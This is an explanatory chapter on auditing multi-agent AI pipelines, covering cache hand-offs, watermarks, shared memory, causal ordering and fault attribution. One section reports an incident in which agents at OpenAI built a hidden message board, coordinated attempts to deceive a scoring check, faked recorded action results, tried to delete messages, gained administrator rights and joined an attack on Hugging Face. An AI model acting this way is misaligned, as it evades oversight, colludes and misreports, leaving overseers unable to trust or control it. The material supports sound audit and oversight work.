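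Builders of such systems often credit their gains to the exchange of latent thoughts. These results show that a better benchmark score isn't enough evidence for that. According to Cheng and colleagues, a separate audit of LatentMAS by Zhang and Emu reached the same conclusion. Even where information clearly passed between models, the cached text may have carried it. When LatentMAS discarded the text entries and handed over only the latent thoughts, accuracy on the word-pair task fell from 100% to about 3.5%. Most answers also lost the required format, so this doesn't prove that the latent thoughts contained nothing useful.

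### A readable sentence beside the cache

A builder might try to keep a cache hand-off auditable by having the sender also write a short summary. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests this approach. Several specialist agents each read part of the evidence. Each writes a short visible statement, which the paper calls a commitment, and passes its full cache to a coordinator that answers the question. A verifier reads the statements and can exclude a specialist before its cache reaches the coordinator. A matched text version uses the same roles and questions, but the coordinator receives only the statements.

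The caches came to about 279 megabytes per question. Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, has 36 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each of these contains 128 numbers of two bytes, so a token takes up

2 · 36 · 8 · 128 · 2 = 147,456 bytes

At that rate, 279 megabytes hold the keys and values of roughly 1,900 tokens, which as plain text would fit in about 8 kilobytes.

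On 65 questions that required combining evidence from several specialists, the cache version gave 22 exactly correct answers and the text version gave 15, a difference that could be due to chance. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from different documents, the cache version was right 45.0% of the time and the text version 24.4%.

That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that caches are a better medium than text, because the two coordinators received different information. The text coordinator got a brief statement from each specialist, while the cache coordinator got the keys and values of everything the specialists had read. The text version's lower score may therefore reflect the same loss that Bu and colleagues measured when a pipeline's later stages can't see the original problem. When Brito and Baquero gave a single model all the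 evidence as text, it answered 18 of the 65 questions correctly, between the other two results.

#### What the verifier could judge

The verifier could judge whether a statement looked plausible, but it had no access to the caches. Its judgements of the statements also hardly distinguished dishonest specialists from honest ones. In a test where one specialist per question argued for a wrong answer, the verifier excluded 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%).

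In other tests, Brito and Baquero altered a specialist's cache and left its statement alone. The worst alterations cut correct answers from 21 to zero, and the statements gave no sign of a problem. With the verifier in place, the coordinator got only 9 or 10 answers right, depending on the alteration. They also tried screening the caches for unusual numbers. This caught crude tampering and restored most of the lost accuracy, but it missed changes that kept the numbers within the normal range.

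In this design, the statement is a log entry and not a checkpoint, because the coordinator works from the cache.

### Showing that a cache arrived unchanged

Brito and Baquero got better results by checking whether anyone had changed a cache on its way to the coordinator. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the cache, the visible statement, and the identities of the specialist, session and model. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the cache if the two don't match. The check accepted all 774 unaltered hand-offs and rejected all 295 altered ones. These hand-offs came from older runs for which the researchers had kept only descriptions of the caches, so the check used those descriptions. In separate tests on real cache data, it also detected a change to a single number.

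The code proves that a statement and a cache left the sender together, but not that they agree, because a specialist that produces a bad cache can also compute a valid code for it.

#### A watermark that breaks

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the proof inside the cache itself. Their method adds a fragile watermark, a faint pattern that should break when someone changes the cache. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and each value, along with a pattern of plus and minus signs. The sender then shifts each selected number slightly:

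marked number = original number + α · σ

Here α is the size of the shift and σ is +1 or −1. Someone with the secret key can regenerate the signs, multiply the received numbers by them and average the results. The original numbers mostly cancel out because they are unrelated to the signs, while the shifts add up. The resulting score is close to zero if the mark is absent.

The researchers ran 500 maths problems through a four-agent LatentMAS pipeline, which gave 1,500 hand-offs. They report that the check recognised the mark in every genuine hand-off (100% detection) and never accepted one when it used a wrong key (0% false positives). Genuine scores were at least 0.291 and wrong-key scores were at most 0.007, with the threshold set at 0.01. The mark had no clear effect on accuracy, which changed by between −2.0 and +1.2 points on four benchmarks, within sampling error.

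Recognising an intact mark is easier than noticing a damaged one. With a threshold as low as 0.01, a cache could lose most of its mark and still pass. In one test, Beheshti and Xu changed the values in 17 of the 36 layers but not the keys, which still scored 0.433. The paper's formula averages the key and value scores, so the overall score would have stayed well above the threshold.

The scores for individual layers did reveal the change, falling in all 17 altered layers and in none of the other 19. But the researchers found this by comparing 500 altered caches with clean copies. An auditor of a real run has no clean copy and would need to know what scores are normal for each layer.

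One advantage of the watermark over a separate code is that a checker can still look for stage 1's mark after stage 3 has run, because later agents add entries to a cache without changing the old ones. Beheshti and Xu checked 500 cases after three hand-offs and found the mark in all of them. They present their method as a remedy for compromised senders, but a compromised agent can use its own marking key to mark a corrupted cache. They say that checking marks along the whole pipeline only partly solves this problem.

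#### Unchanged but wrong

Suppose the program that converts contracts into plain text cuts off the page with the inspection clause. Stage 1 computes its cache from the incomplete copy and adds a code and a watermark. Both checks pass because stage 2 receives exactly the numbers stage 1 produced, but the supplier still gets the €48,000 too early.

Integrity checks let an auditor rule out a change to the cache between stages 1 and 2. They compare the cache stage 2 received with the one stage 1 produced, so they can't reveal an error that was already there or show whether stage 2 used the relevant part. Those questions are about what the numbers in the cache represent, and answering them takes different methods.

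### What an auditor can still do

There are four main ways to learn more about a cache hand-off:

| Method | What the auditor may learn | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run a text version | Whether the result depends on passing internal state | An estimated 3.0 seconds per question, compared with 2.4 for caches, on the 65 questions; 1.1 compared with 0.4 on HotPotQA |
| Remove or swap the cache | Whether the receiver used the sender's state for this question | 10,000 answers for each model and benchmark in Cheng and colleagues' tests |
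| Decode the internal state | Some of what the numbers represent | Apparently unmeasured |
| Require text at chosen points | What crossed at those points | Three or four fewer correct answers out of 30 in Jin and colleagues' test, where every hand-off was text |

The two time estimates, from Brito and Baquero, assume that the specialists work in parallel. A text version is useful only if its messages contain enough information. If it leaves out the inspection clause, that omission alone may explain a difference between the versions.

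Swapping caches is the most direct test, and an auditor can adapt it to a single payment. The auditor deletes the inspection clause from a copy of the contract, runs stage 1 on that copy, and gives the new cache to stage 2. If stage 2 withholds payment with the original cache and releases it with the new one, the clause reached stage 2 and affected its output. If stage 2 releases payment both times, the auditor can add the clause to its prompt as text. If it then withholds payment, it can use the clause, but either it didn't get the clause from the cache or it didn't act on it in that form. If the models choose words partly at random, the auditor has to run each condition several times. The auditor also needs access to the running models, which a supplier may not grant.

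Removing caches one at a time can show which agents a result depended on. Brito and Baquero tested every combination of specialists, which takes 15 runs for a question with four. Of the 21 answers the cache version got right in this test, 10 became wrong when the researchers left out one particular specialist. This method identifies which specialist's evidence mattered, but not which part of that evidence.

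Decoding would come closest to reading the cache, but little evidence supports it. Cheng and colleagues describe a test by the designers of LatentMAS in which agents turned their latent thoughts into text and passed on the last 128 tokens. Accuracy on school maths problems was 85.5%, compared with 92.3% for a version that reasoned and communicated in text. The cut to 128 tokens may explain much of the difference. Even a fluent decoded sentence could leave out something the receiving model used, so an auditor would still need to test it by changing the cache.

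Requiring text gives the auditor something to read before the next stage runs, provided the program discards the cache at that point. But the quality of the text matters. When Brito and Baquero replaced one specialist's cache with its short statement, the coordinator got 12 of the 65 questions right, compared with 22 when they left that specialist out. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the coordinator got 46 right with the statement and 45 without the specialist.

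The payment pipeline would gain little from passing a cache from stage 1 to stage 2, because the builder can give stage 2 the contract as text. Stage 2 would have to process the contract again, but the auditor could read everything stage 2 received.

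## How shared memory hides who passed what to whom

In a chain, stage 2 of the payment pipeline can get the payment terms only from stage 1, so an auditor tracing a figure to its source has one hand-off to check. Suppose the builder instead gives all the stages a shared record for each invoice. Stage 1 writes the terms to the record, and stage 2 reads them later. Neither stage sends the other a message, and the record doesn't show who has read it. To reconstruct the path from sender to receiver, the auditor has to match a write with a later read.

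A shared store also creates more possible paths. A chain of n components has n − 1 hand-offs. If all n can read and write the same store, each can pass something to any of the others, which makes n(n − 1) possible paths. Four components have 12 instead of 3, and a hundred have 9,900 instead of 99.

The matching is harder in some kinds of store than in others. A shared document holds one current text that any component may change, so a single reading can mix a sum from one writer with a condition from another. Unless the software keeps old versions, each change also overwrites what earlier readers saw.

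A searchable store keeps passages from past work, and a search program picks out a few that resemble the component's question, often by turning the question and the passages into lists of numbers and choosing the closest matches. An auditor can read every passage in the store, but the component received only a few of them. Repeating the search a month later may not return the same ones, because the store has grown. The trace therefore needs to include both the question and the passages that the search returned.

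New posts on a message board usually don't replace old ones, so the board preserves more of the history. But anyone on the board may read a post, whoever it was meant for, and the name on it is only as reliable as the system's check on who wrote it.

If the store holds internal state, the auditor has the same matching problem and also can't read the entries. The swap test for cache hand-offs can help, but only if the system kept the entry that stage 4 used.

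### Two versions of the payment terms

Suppose the builder adds a component that reads the supplier's invoice. This invoice reader and stage 1 both write to the "terms" field of the shared record, and each new text replaces the old one. Stage 1 extracts the inspection condition correctly this time, but the supplier's invoice lists €48,000 as due now. Stage 4 approves the payment.

Afterwards, the record contains "€48,000, payable after inspection". Stage 4's log contains "terms read" and "payment approved". Stage 4 seems to have ignored the condition, but two different histories leave exactly this evidence:

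| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Invoice reader writes "€48,000 due now" | Invoice reader writes "€48,000 due now" |
| Second | Stage 4 reads the terms and approves | Stage 1 writes "€48,000, payable after inspection" |
| Third | Stage 1 writes "€48,000, payable after inspection" | Stage 4 reads the terms and approves |
| Final record | "€48,000, payable after inspection" | "€48,000, payable after inspection" |
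| Stage 4's log | Terms read, payment approved | Terms read, payment approved |

In history A, stage 4 handled its input correctly but ran too early, so the builder should make it wait for stage 1. In history B, stage 4 had the condition and paid anyway, so the builder has to repair stage 4 itself. The auditor can't tell the two histories apart from the final record, because it is the same in both.

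The store can remove the ambiguity by numbering each version, keeping the old ones and recording which version each component read. For history A, its log would contain:

| Component | Action | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Wrote version 1 | "€48,000 due now" |
| Stage 4 | Read version 1 | |
| Stage 1 | Wrote version 2 | "€48,000, payable after inspection" |

Leaving out any of these measures leaves the auditor with some doubt. Without the record of reads, the auditor has both texts but doesn't know which one stage 4 used. Without the old versions, the auditor knows that stage 4 used version 1 but not what it contained. Without version numbers, the entry for the read is again just "terms read", which doesn't identify the version. A timestamp may help, but clocks on different machines can differ. If one clock puts the read at 10:01:07 and another puts the second write at 10:01:09,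 a three-second error could reverse the order.

The program that runs the store can write this log, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a model's account of what it looked up. But the log shows only what stage 4 received, so the auditor has to rerun stage 4 with version 2 to find out whether the difference in wording mattered.

### The "happened before" relation

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport dealt with the general problem of ordering events without a common clock in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined a relation, "happened before", which he wrote as an arrow:

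- If a and b take place in the same component and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

In a shared store, writing a version can count as sending, and reading that version can count as receiving. In history A, the invoice reader's write happened before stage 4's read, which happened before the approval. Stage 1's write has no arrow to or from any of these events. Lamport calls two unconnected events concurrent, even if they occurred an hour apart by the clock. The happened-before relation is therefore only a partial order, meaning it orders some pairs of events but not others.

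An auditor can draw two conclusions about cause from the arrows. If a → b, then a may have influenced b. If there is no arrow from a to b, then a can't have influenced b through any channel in the log. With the second conclusion, the auditor can rule out stage 1's write as a cause of the approval in history A without running an experiment. The first only helps the auditor choose which events to change in a rerun.

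Version numbers show the order in which stages saved their outputs, but not whether one stage read another's output. Stage 1 may have saved version 2 without ever reading version 1, which came from the invoice reader. If the log shows no read by stage 1, then stage 1 replaced the invoice reader's text without knowing what it contained.

Lamport also described a counter that respects the relation. Each component adds one to its count at every event and attaches the count to whatever it sends. A receiver sets its own count to one more than the larger of the two. Then

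if a → b, then C(a) < C(b)

where C is the count. The reverse doesn't hold. In history A, the invoice reader's write gets the number 1, stage 4's read gets 2 and the approval gets 3. Stage 1 reads the contract (1) and writes the terms (2). Its write has a lower number than the approval but had no effect on it. Sorting the log by these numbers gives one tidy sequence, which is easy to mistake for a chain of causes.

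All of this assumes the log covers every channel. If stage 1 could also send stage 4 a message outside the store, the missing arrow would not show that stage 4 received nothing from stage 1. Two components may also write the same thing because both read the same contract, even with no path between them.

### Memory that carries internal state between runs

A memory store can outlast a single run. Suppose the pipeline keeps a list of numbers about each supplier. For every invoice, a model reads the list into its first layer and writes a new list from its last layer. After a thousand invoices, the list is the product of a thousand rounds of computation, none of which had to pass through text. Each round increases the opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points.

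With Gemma 3 1B, whose depth for one pass is 1,954, the chain would be roughly 1.9 million steps long after a thousand invoices, although no single run is deeper than before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot calculate a limit on this depth from only the number of layers, the length of the text and the width of the model. Counting how often the model has run or written to the memory as well would give a limit, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring. A builder could keep it lower by clearing the list regularly. For example, clearing it after every ten invoices would limit the depth to about 19,000.

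The chain grows like this only if results from late layers return to an early layer. A store of KV caches adds hardly any depth if each layer reads only from its matching layer, and the same is true of a direct cache hand-off.

Text memories don't add to the depth, because the count starts again at every readable point. But Sheffield and colleagues don't count text as readable if it serves as a cipher for internal state, so a supplier file written that way would look like notes but add depth, just as a list of numbers would. Ordinary notes can still do damage, since a false "no conditions" in the supplier file can mislead every later run that reads it.

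### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI created a shared store that nobody had planned. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and they began leaving messages there in folder names. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

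OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research published an outside review. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could reconstruct in six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the review's scope and could remove confidential details. It gave the team free computing credits but did not pay for the work.

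Agents had used a message board before the July one. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note on the server asking for a file it couldn't find, and other agents began discovering such notes the next day. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login. When many runs share a login, it can't identify which run wrote a note. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board. But OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that the board existed or that the messages were significant.

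Three hours after the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, five days after the board started, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI gave the reviewers a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The reviewers identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them.

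#### Matching messages to agents

With 1,200 agents, about 1.4 million ordered pairs could have passed something from one agent to the other. To find out which pairs did, Wijk and colleagues matched the board's entries with the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. With an early set of about 285 transcripts, they found the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about Hugging Face, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found 6. With about 1,300 transcripts, a search traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely agent. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, since the second covered messages on all subjects. But the reviewers had the full copy of the board both times, so the improvement came from the additional transcripts.

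They had less evidence of reads than of writes. For each part of an agent's transcript, they used an AI model to pick out up to ten of the most important board entries that the agent had read and reacted to, then matched these with the writes. This reconstruction would miss any message that an agent read without visibly reacting to it.

The names on the messages were another weak point. Agents chose their own names, and the reviewers at first didn't know whether a name always referred to the same agent. The fuller set of transcripts showed that it usually did. But on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Another agent wrote in its reasoning: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

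Agents then started signing messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, agents had published keys under 19 names and the board held 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. A valid signature shows that a message came from whoever holds the key for a given name, but not which agent that is. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

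#### Order and influence

The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them. When two messages are a few seconds apart, estimates like these can't show which came first, but the order is clear if a transcript shows one agent reading the other's message.

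A timeline can misleadingly suggest that an idea spread from agent to agent, as it does with the agents' mailboxes. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave messages for it, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one too. In its reasoning, it treated the mailbox as a new idea, prompted by the clutter on the board, and the reviewers believe it had not copied the first. Some eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes an agent had inspected it and copied the pattern. Only for this last step did the reviewers have evidence that one agent's action influenced another's, which Lamport would draw as an arrow between them.

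The agent that founded the main board did not know that another board had started on the same server about five hours earlier. It later wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own messages had helped to inspire those agents.

#### False entries

Errors spread through the board as well. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. They had found a way to work out the expected answers, but believed that a second check of their transcripts would reject answers obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. The founder of the board passed this belief about a second check on to a newly arrived agent with the same task, which then coordinated hundreds of others in looking for ways around the check. Attempts to deceive the scoring system probably accounted for most activity on the board between the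 evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

It's hard to say how much of this false belief came from the board, because the agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and drawn the same conclusion from it. Two agents that share the belief may have got it from each other or separately from the paper.

The path a claim took is clearer in another case. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset without warning, and agents posted theories about when this would happen next. One announced a regular pattern on very little evidence, and others soon refuted it. Later, another agent inferred a new interval from two waves of resets and warned others about the next one. It persuaded them to bring their plans forward, but no reset came at the predicted time.

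#### Gaps in the records

A reset erased the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent, which sent two of the 100 sampled messages, later found posts of its own that it didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some communication took place elsewhere, including on outside services, though they think it was a small part of the total.

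The records may also contain falsehoods. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of an action. The cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but better fakes might leave no sign. Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The reviewers saw no attempt succeed and think it unlikely that anyone materially altered their copy, but they can't rule it out, because agents had administrator rights on the machines running Artifactory by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The version history in the payment example has the same weakness if the components can change it, so the builder should store it where the components can't write to it.

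The volume of material also led to errors, because the reviewers had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers checked what they could by hand and expect some mistakes to remain.

The reviewers could say even less about the boards before July. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's report adds that the company preserved the old server's storage, so the data may still exist. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the switch.

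Two days later, agents were leaving messages on the new server. OpenAI notes that they ran on a model it had trained while the earlier boards were in use. If the model learned the habit in training, the earlier boards influenced these agents through the model's weights, and even a complete log of reads and writes on the new server would not show that influence.

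## Checking components in the order they ran

In an ordered-component audit, the auditor goes through a pipeline's components in the order they ran, tests each one's output against the input it actually received, and looks for the earliest one that fails. The name is only a description, and no standard method for such audits has emerged. In their review, Davis and colleagues found proposals in more than 28 different forms, including scorecards, simulations and plug-ins.

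### From the input forwards

The auditor starts by accepting the pipeline's input, here the contract, and compares stage 1's output with it. If the output passes, the auditor confirms that stage 2 received it unchanged, tests stage 2's output against it, and continues down the chain. If x_k is the input that stage k received and y_k is the output it produced, then

first fault = the smallest k for which y_k is wrong given x_k

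In the €48,000 run, the audit can end after one test, because stage 1's output lacks the inspection condition. An auditor can go on to look for more faults, but still has to judge each stage by its own input. All four outputs lack the condition, so an auditor who compared each with the contract would count four faults, and the builder might then change three stages that work.

A run can also pass every test and still end badly. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, describes a self-driving car in which one component detects cars, another detects pedestrians, and a third plans a path from their outputs. Ng concludes that the design must be flawed if each component does as well as a person would with the same input but the car still drives worse than a person who can see the camera images. Here, the planner needs to know where the lane markings are, and neither detector reports them.

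The payment pipeline would have this problem if the instructions to stage 1 left no place for conditions, because every stage would then pass its check. The auditor would have to look at what the builder asked each stage to hand over. A forward audit also misses any fault introduced before its starting point, such as a contract truncated before stage 1 read it.

### From the outcome backwards

An auditor can also work backward from the payment, from stage 4 to stage 1, checking at each stage whether the input already contained the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, automate this kind of search with a language model. They attribute the problem to a step only if it received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output. Otherwise, the search moves upstream.

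Reaching stage 1 of the €48,000 run takes four tests working backwards and one working forwards. If stage 4 had made the only mistake, finding it would have taken one test working backwards and four working forwards. Working backwards is most useful in a large system, where most components may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used it on a very large system in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The social network X has published much of the code that chooses which posts each user sees, about 615,000 lines of it. Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and followed each decision back to the components and data behind it. They traced every signal until they either found its source in the published code or reached something X had not released. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider can inspect:

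| What the published code contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The logic and its settings | A rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| The logic, but not the settings used in production | The 30 weights that combine predictions about a post into a score, all set to zero in the release |
| Only a call to an outside service | The model that predicts whether a user will like or reply to a post |
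| Only a name | A table of "evergreen" content that gets extra chances to appear |

The audit found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something missing from the release. Bekavac and Mayer would have counted many more if they had not checked which code the current product can reach. The release still includes three pipelines from 2023 that no longer run, and their files refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define. The payment pipeline's code might likewise contain a program that once checked contract conditions but is no longer called. An auditor who read the code without tracing it back from the approval could wrongly conclude that the pipeline still checks those conditions.

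Their audit covers what the code can do, not what happened in a particular run. This lets an auditor find routes that no recorded run has taken. But many of X's components have switches whose production settings are secret, so the code doesn't show which components are active. A trace of one payment would show which were active for that payment.

### Two rules for the responsible step

Suppose the builder gives stage 4 the original contract as well as the risk summary, and tells it to check the contract before approving anything. Stage 1 drops the inspection condition as before. Stage 4 overlooks the clause in the contract and approves the payment. Both stages made a mistake, and researchers have published two rules for deciding which of them is responsible for the failure.

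Wang and colleagues use what might be called the reversal rule:

responsible step = the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use an inevitability rule:

responsible step = the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails

The two rules give different answers for this payment:

| Stage | Would correcting it have stopped the payment? | Could the run still have ended well afterwards? |
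|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract terms | Yes, because the later stages would have received the condition | Yes, because stage 4 could still find it in the contract |
| 2. Compute sum due | It made no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 3. Write risk summary | It made no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 4. Approve payment | Yes | No |

Stage 1 is responsible under the reversal rule, but stage 4 is responsible under the inevitability rule. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it. They assign the failure to the verifier because the run was recoverable until then.

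They also write that the later component must be "explicitly responsible" for checking, but their formula doesn't include that condition. The difference matters if stage 4 receives the contract as an attachment and its instructions say only to check the risk rating. Stage 4 could still have read the clause and refused, so the formula attributes the error to stage 4. But nobody had asked it to read the clause, so the written explanation attributes the error to stage 1. An auditor needs to read stage 4's instructions before applying the rule.

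The phrase "every possible continuation" is also a problem because language models usually generate text partly at random, so there is nearly always a tiny chance that stage 4 will refuse a payment for no good reason. Read literally, the rule would make stage 4 responsible even in the original pipeline, where it received only a reassuring summary. A workable version needs a threshold, such as treating failure as inevitable once the chance of a good outcome falls below 5%. In the original pipeline, that probably happens as soon as stage 1 drops the condition, but with a competent stage 4 that checks the contract, it happens only when stage 4 approves the payment.

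Which rule to use depends on what the buyer wants to know. The reversal rule identifies where the condition first disappeared, while the inevitability rule identifies the last safeguard that could realistically have stopped the payment. A report that names only one stage should state which rule the auditor used.

### Replaying a run with one output corrected

The reversal rule depends on what would have happened if one step had gone differently. An auditor can find out by replaying the run from that step with a corrected output. For the €48,000 payment, the auditor replaces stage 1's output with "€48,000 to the supplier, payable only after inspection" and runs stages 2 to 4 again. The correction should contain only information that was available to stage 1. If the auditor also wrote that no inspection had taken place, stage 4 might block the payment because of information that wasn't in the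 contract.

Ng gives a procedure for finding which component caused an error in a chain of three, A, B and C. A person first replaces A's output with a perfect one and runs B and C on it. If the final result is now right, the person attributes the error to A. If not, the person replaces B's output with a perfect one and runs C, then attributes the error to B if the result is right and to C if it is still wrong. Repeating this for many failed runs shows which component causes the largest share of the errors.

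The procedure always assigns the error to one component, even when two are faulty. Suppose stage 1 drops the inspection condition, and stage 2 would have dropped it anyway because its output has no place for conditions. Correcting stage 1's output doesn't change the final result, because stage 2 still drops the condition. Correcting stage 2's output leads to a refusal, so Ng's procedure assigns the error to stage 2. A forward audit would assign it to stage 1, but the builder has to repair both stages.

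Correcting one component's output can even make the final result worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions images. A detector lists the things in the image, a language model writes possible captions from the list without seeing the image, and a third component picks the best caption. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

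Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the components' outputs for 1,000 images and measured how much the captions improved. Correcting the last component's choice of caption helped most (27%), followed by correcting the detector (18%) and the language model (3%). The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more. The team also recommends testing corrections in combination, because two components may depend on each other so closely that correcting either alone doesn't help.

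#### Why one replay is not enough

If a model chooses words partly at random, replaying stages 2 to 4 might give a different decision even without a correction. A single refusal after correcting stage 1 could therefore be luck. The auditor needs to replay the run many times with the correction and many times without it, and compare the results:

effect of the correction = share of payments refused with stage 1 corrected − share refused with stage 1 unchanged

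The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the correction raises refusals from 10% to 90%, ten runs of each version will nearly always show the difference. If it raises them only from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

If stage 4 refuses in 40% of unchanged replays, the original approval was partly bad luck, and correcting stage 1 isn't the only change that could have prevented it.

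Some software lets the auditor fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Fixing the seed makes a comparison less noisy, but the result then applies only to that seed. It also helps less once the correction has changed the text, because the same random number can then select a different word.

### Searching a long run by halves

Testing every stage is easy when there are four, but some runs have dozens or hundreds. Suppose someone runs a 64-stage pipeline twice with the same input and settings. Every stage should give the same result both times, but the final outputs differ, and the auditor wants to know where the two runs diverged.

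The auditor can search by bisection, starting in the middle by comparing the two runs' outputs at stage 32. If they match, a divergence must lie in the second half, because the runs differ at the end. Otherwise, there must be one in the first half. Each comparison halves the number of candidate stages, so six comparisons reduce 64 candidates to one. For n stages, the search takes log₂ n comparisons, rounded up.

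If the runs diverge at stage 41 and stay different, the search goes like this:

| Stage compared | Do the outputs match? | Stages still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Yes | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | No | 33 to 48 |
| 40 | Yes | 41 to 48 |
| 44 | No | 41 to 44 |
| 42 | No | 41 and 42 |
| 41 | No | 41 |

The search always finds a divergence, but not necessarily the earliest. Suppose the runs differ from stage 5 to stage 19, happen to agree from stage 20 to stage 49, and differ again from stage 50. The outputs of stage 32 match, so the search moves to the second half and ends at stage 50.

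To prevent this, the pipeline can store a short code after each stage that depends on everything up to that point:

h_k = H(h_{k−1}, y_k)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code that is practically unique to it. Each code includes the previous one, so once the two runs differ, all their later codes differ too, even where the outputs agree again. In this example, the codes for stage 32 would not match, and the search would end at stage 5. Cryptographers call such a code a commitment, because any later change to the history would produce a code that doesn't match the original.

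Bisecting two runs to find where they diverge is useful mainly when the runs should have been identical. If the pipeline chooses words at random, two good runs may differ from stage 1 onwards, so a divergence isn't necessarily a fault.

#### Questions that bisection can answer

An auditor with only one run might try to bisect it by checking whether the output of each stage is correct. This can go wrong if later stages repair errors. In the following eight-stage run, stage 3 makes an error, stage 5 repairs it, and stage 7 makes a new error that nothing can repair:

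| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is its output correct? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is failure now inevitable? | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An auditor using binary search to find the first incorrect output would find that stage 4 is wrong, stage 2 is right and stage 3 is wrong, and would stop at stage 3. But stage 5 repaired that error, and stage 7 caused the run to fail. With a different pattern of errors and repairs, the search could also miss the first error.

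Bisection works on the inevitability question because the answer changes at most once, from "no" to "yes". If every continuation after stage 7 fails, then every continuation after stage 8 also fails, since each of those is also a continuation from stage 7. The auditor gets "no" for stages 4 and 6 and "yes" for stage 7, so three checks are enough to show that failure became inevitable at stage 7.

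Checking each stage takes a lot of compute because the auditor has to replay the rest of the pipeline many times from that point. Using a threshold also weakens the guarantee, because the chance of a good outcome might fall to 4% after one stage and then rise to 80% when a later stage unexpectedly detects the problem. The auditor should therefore test some later stages before relying on the result.

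Having a language model search a trace this way is no substitute for replaying it. Chen and colleagues found that a model using binary search identified the right step in only about 13% of failed runs, less than half its rate when it read the whole trace at once.

### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds where machine-learning computations diverge. A client pays two or more companies to run the same job, such as training a model or using one to produce answers. If the companies return different results, a referee works out which to accept. The referee needs little computing power, so the client can fill that role. The idea comes from earlier cryptographic work on ordinary computer programs, in which the referee used binary search to find the step where two parties diverged and recomputed only that step.

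A training job consists of many steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly. Verde settles a dispute in two phases:

1. The referee finds the training step where the companies diverged. Each company saves the state of its model at intervals during training and sends the referee a hash of each saved state. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ. The companies then rerun only the interval before that point, with more frequent saves, until they have narrowed the dispute to one step.
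2. The referee finds the operation where they diverged within that step. Each training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The companies send hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee again finds the first pair that differ.

The referee then has to recompute at most one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Sometimes the referee doesn't have to compute anything, for instance when one company used an operation that isn't part of the client's model.

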